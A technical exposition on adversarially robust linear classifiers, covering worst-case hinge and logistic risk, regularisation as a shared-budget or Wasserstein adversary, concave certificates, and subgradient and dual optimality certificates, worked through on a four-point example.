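The proof treats the two labels separately. When y = +1, the loss falls as the score rises, so the largest loss occurs at the lowest score. When y = −1, it occurs at the highest score. The argument uses neither linearity nor convexity. For a linear classifier with bias b, the transformed function is w·x + b − yε‖w‖∗, and multiplying it by y gives the robust margin. Ψf depends on the label, so it can't be deployed as a classifier. It is useful because the adversarial risk of f equals the ordinary risk of Ψf, to which the standard tools of learning theory apply.

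A loss that rises on both sides of its minimum needs two transformed functions. Khim and Loh split the squared error into a part that grows when the prediction is too high and a part that grows when it is too low. They evaluate the first at the highest score the adversary can reach and the second at the lowest, then take the larger result. For a linear model, this still gives the exact worst-case squared loss from earlier.

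For neural networks the worst score is hard to compute, so the tree transform replaces Ψ with an upper bound. It lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for every path from the input to the output. Each path starts with a linear function of the input, and the dual norm gives the worst case of that function. A real adversary must use the same perturbation for every path, so the bound can be loose. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero, but for x above ε and label +1 the tree transform shifts the two copies of x in opposite directions and returns −2ε. The number of paths is the product of the layer widths, so the exact calculation is infeasible for large networks.

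Their multiclass version has a similar weakness even for linear classifiers. It applies the binary transformation to each class score separately, lowering the correct class's score by ε‖w_y‖∗ and raising the score of every other class j by ε‖w_j‖∗. The margin against class j therefore falls by ε(‖w_y‖∗ + ‖w_j‖∗), which by the triangle inequality is at least the true reduction, ε‖w_y − w_j‖∗. In the three-class example, the reduction is 1.6 instead of 1.13, and the cross-entropy bound is 1.536 instead of the pairwise form's 1.188. At radius 0.6 the point is safe, and the pairwise formula gives a robust margin of 0.15, but the separate transformation gives −0.2.

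Adding the same vector to every w_k changes all the scores at an input equally, so every prediction and every successful attack stays the same. However, it changes the individual norms, and the separate version of the bound depends on these. Subtracting the mean of the class vectors first can therefore tighten that version. In the example, this reduces the estimated loss of margin from 1.6 to 1.38, still above the exact 1.13.

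## Regularised training as an exact worst case under a shared budget

If the adversary may move each point by up to ε, the average hinge loss plus ε‖w‖∗ is only an upper bound on the robust hinge risk. The same expression is the exact worst case for a stronger adversary, who can divide a total budget of nε among the n points in any way. This adversary can move every point by ε, or move a single point by nε and leave the rest unchanged. Practitioners usually add a norm penalty to prevent overfitting, so many already train against this adversary unintentionally.

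### Proof for the hinge loss

Fix w and suppose the adversary moves point i by εᵢ, where the εᵢ sum to at most nε. The margin of point i falls by at most εᵢ‖w‖∗. The hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so the total loss rises by at most nε‖w‖∗ and the average by at most ε‖w‖∗.

The adversary can achieve this increase if at least one point has a positive hinge loss, meaning a margin below 1. From there the loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. Spending the whole budget on that one point, in the worst direction, raises the total loss by nε‖w‖∗. The worst-case average is therefore

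average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) + ε‖w‖∗.

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) makes this argument under the assumption that no linear classifier separates the training data. Every w then misclassifies at least one point, and that point has positive loss. The theorem covers a family of adversaries, including one who may move only a single point. These adversaries all have the same worst case, because an attack on one point already achieves the maximum. The penalty uses the dual of the attack's norm, so an ℓ1 penalty corresponds to an ℓ∞ attack. The standard support vector machine penalises the squared ℓ2 norm, which gives the same solutions as the unsquared norm after a change in the penalty's weight.

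On separable data the equivalence can fail. Take the four-point dataset without (−1, 0) and let ε = 0.1, so that the shared budget is 0.3. At w = (10/7, 0) the smallest margin is 10/7, and the adversary can lower it by at most 3/7, so every hinge loss stays at zero and the true worst case is zero. The regularised objective equals 1/7 at this w, and its minimum is 0.1, at the shorter vector (1, 0). Xu and colleagues point out that the regularised objective is still a valid upper bound. They add that a Gaussian kernel (a way of fitting curved boundaries) makes any training set separable, so the equivalence can fail for any support vector machine that uses one.

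The full four-point dataset meets the condition only because the classifiers have no bias term. With a bias, the boundary where the first coordinate equals −1.5 would separate the classes.

Later papers often misreport the theorem as a result about separate budgets. For example, the abstract of Ginodi's (2010) master's thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification*, describes an adversary who may move the points within a ball of fixed radius, although the first chapter states the shared constraint correctly. For separate budgets, the regularised objective is exact at a given w only if every clean margin is at most 1. Otherwise the adversary wastes some of the budget on points whose margins are too large to incur a loss.

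### The four points under both adversaries

At ε = 0.5, the four points share a budget of 2. For weights (a, 0), the regularised objective is 1 − a/2 up to a = 1/2 and (1 + a)/2 from there to a = 1, after which it keeps rising. Its minimum is 0.75, at w = (0.5, 0). A nonzero second weight cannot lower the objective, because the objective is convex and doesn't change when that weight changes sign. If each point has a separate budget of 0.5, the minimum is 2/3, at w = (2/3, 0).

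| Classifier | Clean hinge risk | Worst case, 0.5 per point | Worst case, 2 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (2/3, 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

At w = (0.5, 0) no margin exceeds 1, so every way of dividing the budget adds the same total loss, provided each perturbation points in the worst direction. At w = (2/3, 0), an attack of size 0.5 lowers the margins of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) from 4/3 to 1, which adds no loss. The shared-budget adversary avoids this waste by using its whole budget on (−1, 0), whose loss rises from 5/3 to 3.

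Both weight vectors point in the same direction, so they have the same robust error at every radius. On other datasets the two objectives can also give different directions.

### From shared budgets to Wasserstein balls

This result generalises from moving data points to moving probability mass, and the general version also holds for separable data and for the logistic loss. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

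The training set can be treated as a distribution that places mass 1/n on each of n points. A transport plan turns this distribution into another by specifying how much mass moves from each point to each new location. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the smallest average distance the mass can move under any such plan. The type-∞ distance is the smallest possible value of the maximum distance that any of the mass moves. For p between 1 and ∞, the type-p distance is the pth root of the average pth power of the distance moved, again minimised over plans.

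A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the training set. The adversary picks the distribution in the ball with the highest average loss. If points with different labels are infinitely far apart, the adversary can move only the inputs. In a type-∞ ball, each training point has its own budget and can move by up to ε. A type-1 ball limits only the average distance moved, so the n training points share a total budget of nε.

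The type-1 adversary is slightly stronger than Xu and colleagues' adversary, because a transport plan can split a pile. Suppose every margin is above 1. The adversary can take a tiny fraction of one pile and move it very far. Moving it until its margin falls to 1 uses budget without adding loss, but this share of the budget becomes negligible as the total distance grows. The adversary can therefore bring the average loss as close as desired to the regularised value, whether or not the data are separable.

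The logistic loss needs the same device. Its slope approaches 1 in magnitude only at very negative margins, so an adversary who moves whole points can't reach the regularised value. For w = (2/3, 0) and ε = 0.5, the clean logistic risk is 0.491 in natural logarithms. The worst-case risk is 0.620 with separate budgets, 0.752 with a shared budget for moving whole points, and 0.824 over the type-1 ball, which equals the clean risk plus ε‖w‖∗.

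*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) obtained regularised logistic regression as a special case of this kind of problem, where the penalty coefficient equals the radius of the ball. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) recovered exact regularised forms for both the logistic and hinge losses. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem that includes the same result as the case with no prior knowledge about w. The theorem requires no assumption about the input distribution.

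These exact forms require a linear score, a type-1 ball, fixed labels and inputs that can move anywhere. If inputs must stay within a bounded range, as pixel values do, the adversary may be unable to move them as far as the worst case requires, so the regularised form is in general only an upper bound. If changing a label has a finite cost, the problem no longer reduces to the ordinary regularised objective; *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) obtains that objective by letting the cost tend to infinity.

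The squared loss needs a different ball because it grows faster than distance, so moving a small amount of probability mass very far makes the type-1 worst case infinite for any nonzero w. For linear regression, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that a type-p ball with p of at least 2 is equivalent to giving each point its own budget under one joint limit. For p = 2, the limit applies to the sum of the squared budgets, and the worst case is (√R + ε‖w‖∗)², where R is the clean squared risk. This equals the previous section's upper bound on the separate-budget squared risk, so that bound is also the exact worst case for the shared-budget adversary.

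### Misclassification under a Wasserstein attack

The regularised objective gives the worst-case surrogate loss over the ball, but a user may care more about the worst-case error rate. For a linear classifier this rate is easy to compute, because the distance from each point to the decision boundary is known. The adversary moves the nearest correctly classified points first, until the budget runs out.

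On the four points, any classifier (a, 0) with positive a already misclassifies (−1, 0). The point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the boundary, and the other two are at distance 2. With a type-1 radius of 0.5, moving all the weight at (1, 0) to the boundary uses half the budget. The rest is enough to move half the weight at (2, 1) there too. The worst-case error is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. It is 1/2 in a type-2 ball of the same radius and 1/4 in a type-∞ ball.

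Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the worst-case surrogate loss ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error, for every dataset and radius, only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. No convex surrogate in common use has this form. For the hinge, logistic, exponential and cross-entropy losses, among others, at any radius there is a dataset on which a classifier with robust error arbitrarily close to 1 has a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with robust error 0. Both results hold for every type of ball from 1 to ∞.

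For example, suppose 100 points all have label +1 and lie very far apart. The first classifier gives every input a score of 0.01, so it makes no errors, and its average logistic loss is 0.688. The second gives a score of 0 near 99 of the points and a very high score near the last. A score of 0 counts as an error, so the second classifier is wrong on 99 points, yet its average loss is lower, at 0.686. Because the points are so far apart, the adversary can hardly change either loss.

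The second classifier is not linear. The theorems allow any scoring function and any dataset, so they rule out a universal guarantee but do not show how often regularised training misranks linear classifiers on real data. The paper's experiments with neural networks have a similar limit. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one network had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than another. Le and colleagues also compared eight pairs of networks on single images, but they had selected images that only the network with the lower loss misclassified.

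For neural networks the distance to the boundary is unknown, so they built a two-stage attack. The first stage searches for misclassified inputs near each data point and moves each one back towards the original until it is close to the boundary. The second stage solves a linear program to determine how much of each point's weight to move, given the shared budget. Since the search can miss nearby errors, the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

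For each dataset, the table gives one ResNet-18 network's lowest accuracy under any tested attack. The attacks use the ℓ∞ norm with a radius of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean | Type-∞ | Type-2 | Type-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

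The second stage matters only when points share a budget. In the type-2 ball, an earlier attack that moved each point's full weight to one place reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7%. Adding its outputs to the candidates, refining them and reallocating the weight reduced accuracy to 31.4%. In the type-∞ ball, reallocation changed accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points.

### Concave certificates

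The regularised form requires the loss to have a bounded slope, which the 0-1 loss does not have. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds the worst case without assuming the loss is convex, differentiable or bounded in slope. The framework starts from a rate function for each data point, which gives the largest rise in the loss when the point moves by at most t.

For a type-1 ball, the upper bound is the value at ε of the lowest concave function that is nowhere below any of these rate functions. The average loss cannot rise by more than this. For the lower bound, each data point contributes the greatest height at ε of any straight line from the origin to a point on its rate function with t ≥ ε. The worst-case rise in average loss is at least the average of these heights over the data.

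For a linear classifier with the hinge or logistic loss, both bounds equal ε‖w‖∗, so the framework recovers the regularised form without improving on it. But it also applies directly to the 0-1 loss. On the four points, with w = (a, 0), the largest rate function jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 1. The lowest concave function above it equals t up to t = 1, so at ε = 0.5 the error can rise by at most 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75. The lower bound on the rise is the average of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which is 0.25, so the worst-case error is at least 0.5. The exact value, 5/8, lies between the two bounds. Unlike the regularised hinge risk, these bounds do not depend on the length of w.

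Chu also proves that both bounds fall or stay the same as the type of ball goes from 1 to ∞, as the true worst case does. For finite p, the bounds are either both finite at every radius or both infinite at every radius, so they also show when the worst case is infinite, as it is for the squared loss in a type-1 ball.

For a linear classifier, counting the errors that need the smallest perturbations is easy and exact, so the certificates are more useful for other models. The rate functions for those models are often too hard to compute, so Chu replaces them with a looser bound built up layer by layer. In a test with a small neural network that predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid, this bound was still tighter than the usual one based on the steepest slope.

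### Choosing between the two adversaries

The choice depends on what limits the changes to the inputs. Spam senders, for example, each alter their own messages, and if one sender changes a message less, the others cannot change theirs more. Separate budgets fit this case, and the robust hinge risk is the natural objective. The regularised objective also bounds this risk, but on robustly separable data, minimising it gives weights with a positive loss even though other weights would bring the robust hinge risk to zero.

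A shared budget suits disturbances whose total size is roughly known but whose split across the training samples is not, such as measurement noise or a few badly corrupted records. Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to set the budget without cross-validation. If the total disturbance has a known distribution, nε can be set to its expected value, because the penalty is proportional to the budget. Setting nε to the 95th percentile of the total instead gives an upper bound on the disturbed training loss that holds with probability at least 95%.

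Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative, whereas the shared budget gives the higher risk in the four-point example, because the two comparisons use separate budgets of different sizes. Xu and colleagues compare a shared total of nε with separate budgets of nε per point, which are large enough to include every attack the shared budget allows. In the example, each point may move by only ε, so the shared-budget adversary can copy any attack made under separate budgets. Reusing a radius chosen for one adversary with the other therefore requires recalculating the risk.

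## Certifying an optimal solution with subgradients and dual bounds

A robust classifier can perform badly because the objective was a poor choice or because the solver stopped too early, and the weights w alone do not show which. *Primal-Dual Rates and Certificates* (Dünner, Forte and colleagues, 2016) notes that the cause is often hard to diagnose in large-scale learning. For a convex objective, an optimality certificate can rule out that the solver stopped too early. The certificate here is one number per training point, and anyone can check it with a few sums, without knowing how the solver found w.

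### Zero in the subdifferential

A vector w minimises a convex function F exactly when zero is a subgradient of F at w. This follows from setting v = 0 in the definition of a subgradient, which gives F(u) ≥ F(w) for every u. Where F is differentiable, the condition is that the gradient is zero. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) build their optimality tests on this rule in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*.

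The chain rule gives the subgradients of the robust surrogate risk. The loss at point i is φ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗). Because φ never increases, its slope at the robust margin is −sᵢ for some sᵢ ≥ 0. The robust margin itself changes with w at the rate yᵢxᵢ − εv, where v is a subgradient of the dual norm at w. Writing αᵢ = sᵢ/n for the weight of point i and averaging over the data, every subgradient of the risk has the form

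−Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ + ε(Σ αᵢ)v.

Each point could use a different v, but a weighted average of subgradients of the norm is again a subgradient of the norm, so a single v is enough. The classifier w is therefore optimal exactly when

Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ = ε(Σ αᵢ)v for some v in the subdifferential of ‖w‖∗,

with each αᵢ equal to 1/n times the size of a slope of φ at that point's robust margin.

*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) proves that, for any norm in finite dimensions, a vector v belongs to the subdifferential of ‖w‖∗ exactly when ‖v‖ ≤ 1 and w·v = ‖w‖∗. These conditions are sufficient because they give ‖u‖∗ ≥ u·v = ‖w‖∗ + v·(u − w) for every u, which is the definition of a subgradient. At w = 0 the second condition always holds, so the subdifferential is the entire unit ball of the attack norm.

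Let z = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ be the weighted sum of the signed points yᵢxᵢ, and let A = Σ αᵢ be the total weight. We can then check optimality by verifying that ‖z‖ ≤ εA and w·z = εA‖w‖∗.

For the four points with an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5, the hinge loss does not fully determine the weights at w = (2/3, 0), because two robust margins are exactly 1. The hinge has a kink there, so any slope magnitude from 0 to 1 is allowed.

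| Point | Signed point yx | Robust margin | Allowed slope size | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/12 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/12 |

These weights give z = (1/3, 0) and A = 2/3. The ℓ∞ norm of z is 1/3, which equals εA, and w·z = 2/9 equals εA‖w‖∗. So w = (2/3, 0) minimises the robust hinge risk over all weight vectors in the plane. (Other weights also work: the two creased points can share their total of 1/6 in any proportion.)

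The crease also makes a small gradient a poor test of convergence here. Software that sets the hinge's slope to 0 at margin 1 and the sign of 0 to 0 returns the gradient (0.25, 0) at this exact minimiser. If it instead uses a slope of size 1 at the crease, it returns (−0.5, 0). Neither convention returns the zero subgradient that lies between these two values.

### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem gives the same subgradients using the attacked points. In the convex form that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) quotes, F(w) is the maximum of G(w, δ) over a closed and bounded set of δ. If G is continuous, and convex and differentiable in w with a continuous derivative, the subdifferential of F at w is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the gradients of G with respect to w at the values of δ that attain the maximum.

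For a linear classifier with a smooth loss, holding δ fixed gives the gradient −s y(x + δ), where s is again the size of the slope. Substituting the worst perturbation, δ = −εyv, and using y² = 1 gives −s(yx − εv), which agrees with the chain rule. A solver can therefore compute the worst perturbations, treat the attacked points as ordinary data and differentiate. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) uses the theorem in this way to show that gradient-based adversarial training is a subgradient method for the robust risk.

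The hinge loss is not differentiable at margin 1, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) is the largest value of t(1 − m) over t between 0 and 1. If the adversary chooses t along with δ, every choice gives a linear function of w and the theorem applies.

The theorem requires the true worst perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can give a misleading subgradient. This is a difficulty for neural networks but not for linear classifiers, because their worst perturbation has a closed form.

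Even with an exact attack, a gradient step may not reduce the worst-case loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any one optimal attack reduces this loss if that gradient is nonzero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which the step raises the loss at every learning rate.

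The four points give another example if the radius is raised to 0.6. At w = (0.5, 0) the robust hinge risk is 0.80. Because the second weight is zero, shifting the second coordinate does not change the loss, so a worst-case attack can shift it or leave it alone. If the attack shifts every point by −0.6y(1, 1), the gradient at the attacked points is (−0.4, 0.6), and a step of 0.1 against it leads to (0.54, −0.06), where the risk is 0.82. If the attack leaves the second coordinate alone, the gradient is (−0.4, 0), and the same step size lowers the risk to 0.784. Both vectors are valid subgradients, but only the second gives a descent direction.

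When the underlying loss is differentiable, the robust loss can fail to be differentiable only where several perturbations tie for worst. Under an ℓ2 attack, a nonzero w has a single worst perturbation. Charles and colleagues show that the robust loss is therefore differentiable at every nonzero w if the underlying loss is differentiable and strictly monotone, as the logistic loss is.

### Zero weights under an ℓ∞ attack

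For an ℓ∞ attack the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, whose subgradients are easy to list. The coordinate vⱼ equals the sign of wⱼ when wⱼ is not zero, and can be anything from −1 to 1 when it is. The optimality condition therefore splits into one condition per coordinate:

- if wⱼ ≠ 0, then zⱼ = εA sign(wⱼ);
- if wⱼ = 0, then |zⱼ| ≤ εA.

A feature whose weighted sum zⱼ is below the threshold gets a weight of exactly zero. Small changes to the data usually leave it at zero, because a zero weight only has to satisfy an inequality rather than the equation that a nonzero weight must satisfy. In the four-point example, z₂ = 0 and the threshold is 1/3. Replacing (2, 1) with (2, 5) raises z₂ to 1/3, so the same α still certifies w = (2/3, 0).

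Bach and colleagues derive the same pair of conditions for the lasso, which is least-squares regression with an ℓ1 penalty. The penalty fixes the lasso's threshold in advance, whereas the threshold here is ε times the total weight A, which depends on the solution. For the hinge loss, A is at most the share of points with robust margin 1 or less, so the threshold tends to fall as the fit improves.

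An ℓ2 attack has no such effect. The only subgradient of the ℓ2 norm at any w ≠ 0 is w/‖w‖₂, so the condition for wⱼ = 0 becomes zⱼ = 0, which real data rarely satisfy exactly.

### When the best classifier is w = 0

If the radius is too large, the surrogate's minimiser is w = 0, which gives every input a score of zero. Every robust margin is then zero, so every point has the same slope size s (1 for the hinge loss, 1/2 for the logistic loss in natural logarithms). The vector v can be anything in the unit ball of the attack norm. The optimality condition becomes s‖(1/n)Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ εs, and s cancels. So w = 0 is optimal exactly when

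‖(1/n)Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The test takes one pass over the data and can be run before training. If the inequality is strict, w = 0 is the only minimiser.

For the four points, the mean of the signed points is (1, 0), which has ℓ∞ norm 1, so w = 0 is optimal for every ε ≥ 1. At ε = 1 it ties with other solutions under the hinge loss, since every (a, 0) with a between 0 and 1 has robust hinge risk 1. At ε = 1.5 it is the unique minimiser, but its robust error is 1 because a margin of zero counts as an error. Under the same attack, w = (1, 0) still classifies (2, 1) and (−2, 1) correctly, so its robust error is 1/2. The certificate for w = 0 is valid, but it establishes only that w = 0 minimises the surrogate risk, not the robust error.

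### The hinge dual

The subgradient condition tests whether one proposed w is optimal. The weights α can also give a single lower bound on the risk that holds for every w, so they are useful before the solver has finished.

Write the hinge loss at each point as the maximum of t(1 − m) over t between 0 and 1, where m is the robust margin. Fixing t can only lower the value. With αᵢ = tᵢ/n, the robust hinge risk F(w) therefore satisfies

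F(w) ≥ Σ αᵢ(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖∗) = A − w·z + εA‖w‖∗

for any αᵢ between 0 and 1/n. By the definition of the dual norm, w·z is at most ‖z‖ ‖w‖∗, so

F(w) ≥ A − (‖z‖ − εA)‖w‖∗.

If ‖z‖ ≤ εA, the last term cannot reduce the bound, and F(w) ≥ A for every w. Looking for the best such bound gives the dual problem:

maximise Σ αᵢ subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/n and ‖Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ ε Σ αᵢ.

An α that meets the constraints is called feasible. The duality gap is the risk at w minus the bound from a feasible α, and the risk at w exceeds the minimum risk by at most this gap. At a minimiser, the weights from the subgradient condition are feasible and give w·z = εA‖w‖∗, so the gap is zero. Points with robust margin above 1 then have weight 0, and points with robust margin below 1 have weight 1/n.

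On the four points at ε = 0.5, the dual weights 1/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12 add up to 2/3. The robust hinge losses at w = (2/3, 0) also average 2/3, so the duality gap is zero and w is optimal. The lower bound of 2/3 applies to other classifiers too. The vector (0.5, 0) has a risk of 0.75, so it is within 1/12 of optimal, while (3, 4) has a risk of 2.875.

A weaker bound can be easier to understand. Putting weight 1/4 on (1, 0) and on (−1, 0), and none elsewhere, gives z = 0 and A = 1/2. No linear classifier through the origin can have a robust hinge risk below 1/2, at any radius, because its unperturbed margins on these two points sum to zero.

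### The logistic dual and the bias term

The logistic loss is also a maximum over t between 0 and 1:

ln(1 + e^(−m)) = max over t of [−tm + H(t)], where H(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t).

H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability t, with H(0) = H(1) = 0. The best t is 1/(1 + e^m), the size of the loss's slope at m. The steps that led to the hinge dual now give

maximise (1/n) Σ H(nαᵢ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/n and ‖Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ ε Σ αᵢ.

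The constraints are unchanged, and the entropy replaces the total weight in the objective. For the four points in their usual order, t = 0.286, 0.424, 0.714 and 0.286 is feasible and gives a lower bound of 0.6193. The robust logistic risk at w = (0.61, 0) is 0.6194, so this classifier is within about 0.0001 of optimal. The bound is valid despite rounding because the rounded weights satisfy the constraints.

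A bias term b adds −b Σ αᵢyᵢ to the lower bound. Since b can be any number, the bound survives only if

Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0,

meaning that the two classes carry equal total weight. The earlier certificate for the hinge loss violates this condition, with 7/12 on the positive class and 1/12 on the negative class. Its value of 2/3 is no longer a lower bound once the classifier has a bias. Weights of 1/4 on (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) do satisfy it, with z = (1/4, −1/4) and A = 1/2, and the classifier w = (0.5, 0) with b = 0.75 reaches this value.

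The bias also changes the test for whether w = 0 is optimal, and the test is no longer the same for the two losses. At w = 0, the logistic loss sets b to the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes. The resulting weights give the two classes equal total weight, so w = 0 is optimal exactly when the class means are at most 2ε apart in the attack norm. For the four points, this holds when ε is at least 4/3. With the hinge loss, w = 0 is already optimal from ε = 0.5, where w = 0 with b = 1 also has a risk of 1/2. That classifier predicts +1 for every point and is wrong only on the one negative point.

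### Approximate certificates

A solver that stops early usually returns weights that slightly violate ‖z‖ ≤ εA. For problems with a norm penalty, *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) notes that the duality gap at an infeasible dual point is infinite and therefore uninformative.

When the objective is a loss plus λ‖w‖∗, the dual constraint is ‖z‖ ≤ λ, and Bach and colleagues make an infeasible dual point feasible by scaling it down. This works for the shared-budget objective of the previous section, the clean hinge risk plus ε‖w‖∗, whose constraint is ‖z‖ ≤ ε. On the four points, weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 certify its minimum of 0.75. Scaling fails for the robust hinge risk because multiplying α by any positive number changes ‖z‖ and εA by the same factor, so an infeasible α stays infeasible.

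A bound on the length of w gets round this. Suppose that ‖w‖∗ ≤ W. The inequality behind the hinge dual then gives, for every α with entries between 0 and 1/n,

F(w) ≥ Σ αᵢ − W · max(0, ‖Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖ − ε Σ αᵢ).

The violation now lowers the bound by at most W times its size, so a nearly feasible α gives a bound almost as strong as if it were feasible. For the logistic loss, (1/n) Σ H(nαᵢ) replaces the first sum. Dünner and colleagues use the same technique for a general class of convex problems. They restrict the variable to a ball that contains all the solver's iterates, which leaves the iterates unchanged and makes the gap finite everywhere.

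The bound W needs its own justification. With an explicit penalty λ‖w‖∗ and a nonnegative loss, W can be the loss at zero divided by λ, since any longer vector would have a higher objective than w = 0. The robust hinge risk has no separate penalty, but a strictly feasible α can also provide W. If some α has total weight A and slack σ = εA − ‖z‖ > 0, then F(w) ≥ A + σ‖w‖∗, so vectors with large enough ‖w‖∗ cannot be optimal. On the four points, the weights of 1/4 on (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have slack 1/4, so F(w) ≥ 1/2 + ‖w‖∗/4. Any w at least as good as (0.5, 0), whose risk is 0.75, must therefore have ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1.

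We can instead use the weights from (0.5, 0) itself. All robust margins there are below 1, so every αᵢ is 1/4, which gives z = (1, 0) and A = 1. The violation is 1/2, and with W = 1 the lower bound is 1/2. The gap is therefore 0.25, three times the true distance from the optimum.

Averaging the infeasible weights with the strictly feasible ones works better. If an infeasible α violates the constraint by e and a feasible one has slack σ, a mixture that puts a share σ/(σ + e) on the infeasible α is feasible, because the norm is convex. Here that share is 1/3, and the mixture is 1/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12, which is the optimal certificate. Reaching the optimum this way is luck, but any mixture of this kind gives a valid bound without needing W.

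We can also build a certificate from only the risks and subgradients that a solver returns. Each subgradient defines a linear function that lies on or below F everywhere, and any weighted average of these functions does too. At (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), both with risk 0.75, suitable subgradients give the lower bounds 1 − w₁/2 and 1/2 + w₁/4. Weighting the first by 1/3 and the second by 2/3 cancels the w₁ terms and leaves 2/3, which proves that no classifier has a risk below 2/3 even though neither point is the minimiser. If the slopes do not cancel, a bound on the length of w again limits how far the average can fall.

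Gladin (2026), in *Dimension-Adaptive Accuracy Certificates for Convex Optimization*, studies how to store these linear functions in less memory. Storing N slopes in d dimensions takes Nd numbers. Projecting the slopes onto a smaller space reduces this, but a bound that ignores the discarded parts may be false. Gladin therefore stores an upper limit on the length of each discarded part, along with the size of the space when it was discarded. The size is needed because the space may later grow to include some of what was discarded. In a two-dimensional example with a squared-norm penalty, assuming that an earlier discarded part of length η is perpendicular to the enlarged space gives a "lower bound" that is η/4 above the true minimum.

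### Robustly separable data

On robustly separable data, the robust logistic risk has no minimiser. Scaling up a w with positive robust margins at every point drives the risk towards zero, but no finite w reaches zero. The dual problem gives only the trivial lower bound of zero, because α = 0 is its only feasible point. If every robust margin is positive and α is not zero, then w·z > εA‖w‖∗, which forces ‖z‖ > εA and makes α infeasible. The robust hinge risk does reach zero, but many classifiers achieve this.

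The maximum robust margin is a better target. Fix the length at ‖w‖∗ = 1, so that scaling cannot help, and look for the w whose smallest robust margin is largest. Let pᵢ be nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The smallest margin is at most the weighted average of the margins, so

min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε ≤ w·(Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ) − ε ≤ ‖Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ‖ − ε.

Every choice of p gives an upper bound on the robust margin of any classifier. If the robust margin of w equals the bound from p, then w has the maximum robust margin. The attack radius only subtracts a constant from the margin, so on separable data the same w is best at every radius. For ℓ2 attacks, this w is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, which Charles and colleagues call the most robust linear separator.

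Without (−1, 0), the signed versions of the other three points are (2, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1). The classifier w = (1, 0) has a smallest margin of 1. Putting all the weight p on (1, 0) gives an upper bound of 1, so this margin is optimal. The maximum robust margin is therefore 1 − ε, and the three points are robustly separable at every radius below 1.

By the same inequality, any p with ‖Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ ε certifies that the data are not robustly separable. Conversely, such a p exists whenever the data are not robustly separable. For the full dataset, putting half the weight on (1, 0) and half on (−1, 0) makes this sum zero, so without a bias, the data are not robustly separable at any radius.

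When the classifier has a bias term, the certificate has a geometric form. The balance condition gives each class half of the weight, so Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ is half the difference between a point in the convex hull of the positive class and one in the hull of the negative class. The data fail to be robustly separable exactly when two such points lie within 2ε of each other in the attack norm. Equivalently, the two hulls meet after each is widened by ε in that norm.

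If a point q lies within ε of the convex hulls of both classes, no linear classifier can classify every point correctly under all allowed perturbations. Some allowed perturbation, applied to every positive point, makes a weighted average of the shifted points equal to q. A robust classifier would give all the shifted points positive scores, so it would also give q a positive score. By the same argument for the negative class, it would give q a negative score, which is a contradiction.

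For the four points with a bias, the ℓ∞ distance between the hulls is 1, attained between (−1, 0) and (−2, 1). At ε = 0.4 the data are robustly separable, and w = (1, 0) with b = 1.5 attains the maximum robust margin of 0.1. At ε = 0.5 the widened hulls touch at (−1.5, 0.5), where the corners of the two attack squares meet.

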